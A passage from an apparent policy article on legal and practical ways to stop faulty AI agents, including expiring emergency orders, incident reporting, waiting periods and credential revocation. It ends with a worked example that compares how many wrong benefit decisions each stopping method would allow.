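- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
- state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met.

Affected companies and users could seek a prompt review. These limits would have prevented much of the confusion over the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. They also partly answer the objection that officials could abuse a kill switch. A mistaken order does less damage if it expires, though an agency could renew it repeatedly if reviewers were too deferential.

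An emergency power cannot stop activity that nobody has noticed or traced. During the July breach, an official would not have known which company to order to stop. Perez therefore also proposes rules on evidence. Providers would give deployers their documents on how they tested the system. Deployers would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. If a deployer supplied credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

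Outside evaluators would also gain enforceable rights to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access, but Perez points out that those promises are based on contracts rather than law.

More reports will help only if someone acts on them. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez notes that neither law specifies how the receiving agency should respond or gives it the power to intervene. His proposed deadline for a decision would partly solve this problem in Europe if authorities have enough expert staff to meet it.

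In the second layer, he assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment under an agent's control would need a clearly marked manual switch that anyone present could use without a password. This would help the child in his example of the overheating oven, but it cannot stop an agent moving money between accounts. For such harm, he proposes a waiting period before certain actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a message could be held before it is sent.

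Waiting periods also slow down correct actions, so Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. An ambulance service, for example, could not hold its dispatches for an hour in case one was wrong.

He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. Individuals would have a right to keep their medical and financial records in a "vault" that no agent can access. The records would survive even if both the agent and the mechanism for stopping it failed.

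### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency rents a service that decides 600 claims an hour, day and night. An update by the vendor introduces a fault, and from then on 2% of the decisions are wrong. That is 12 wrong decisions an hour, so the total is:

wrong decisions = 600 × 0.02 × time to stop in hours

The example assumes that the service made no errors before the update, that volume and error rate stay constant afterward, and that nobody corrects a decision during the incident. Staff notice the fault after four hours. The vendor then needs 72 hours to halt the service. The agency can revoke the service's credentials in 36 minutes, including the time to decide, and every connected system then blocks the service immediately.

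| Response | Time to stop | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor halts the service | 4 + 72 = 76 hours | 912 |
| The agency revokes the credentials | 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 hours | About 55 |
| Permissions expire every 8 hours, and the agency refuses to renew them | Between 4 and 12 hours | Between 48 and 144 |

The last row depends on when the permissions expire. The service stops after four hours if they expire just as staff notice the fault, and after twelve if the agency renewed them for another eight hours a moment earlier. If every expiry time in between is equally likely, the average is eight hours, or 96 wrong decisions.

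Under revocation, 48 of the 55 wrong decisions happen before anyone notices the fault. Making revocation instant would prevent only about seven wrong decisions, whereas noticing the fault in two hours instead of four would prevent 24. An agency that can already revoke credentials would therefore gain more from better monitoring than from faster revocation.

If nobody notices the fault and the permissions renew automatically, the errors continue at 288 a day. The agency could require a check before each renewal. If staff reviewed a random sample of 100 decisions made since the fault began, and recognised every wrong one, the chance of finding at least one would be:

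1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

Holding every decision for 24 hours before it took effect would work even better. Staff who noticed the fault after four hours could then block all the wrong decisions, whatever the vendor did. The agency would have to control the queue, and every claimant would wait an extra day even when nothing was wrong.

Revoking the credentials at 4.6 hours instead of waiting for the vendor prevents about 857 wrong decisions but also delays about 42,000 correct ones, or about 49 for each wrong decision prevented. The agency should revoke if a wrong decision does more harm than 49 delays, which is plausible when the service is cutting off people's income and less so when it is misdating letters.

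A manual fallback changes that calculation. If a trained person takes six minutes to decide a claim, the agency would need 60 people on duty at all times to replace the service completely, but six could handle the most urgent tenth of the claims. The agency could make those urgent claims its minimum service, and the remaining claimants would wait.

If the agency had none of these controls, it could truthfully say that only the vendor could stop the service. But it accepted that position by signing a contract that gave the vendor 72 hours. A fault like this one could cause 864 wrong decisions in that time, after the agency's staff have noticed the problem.
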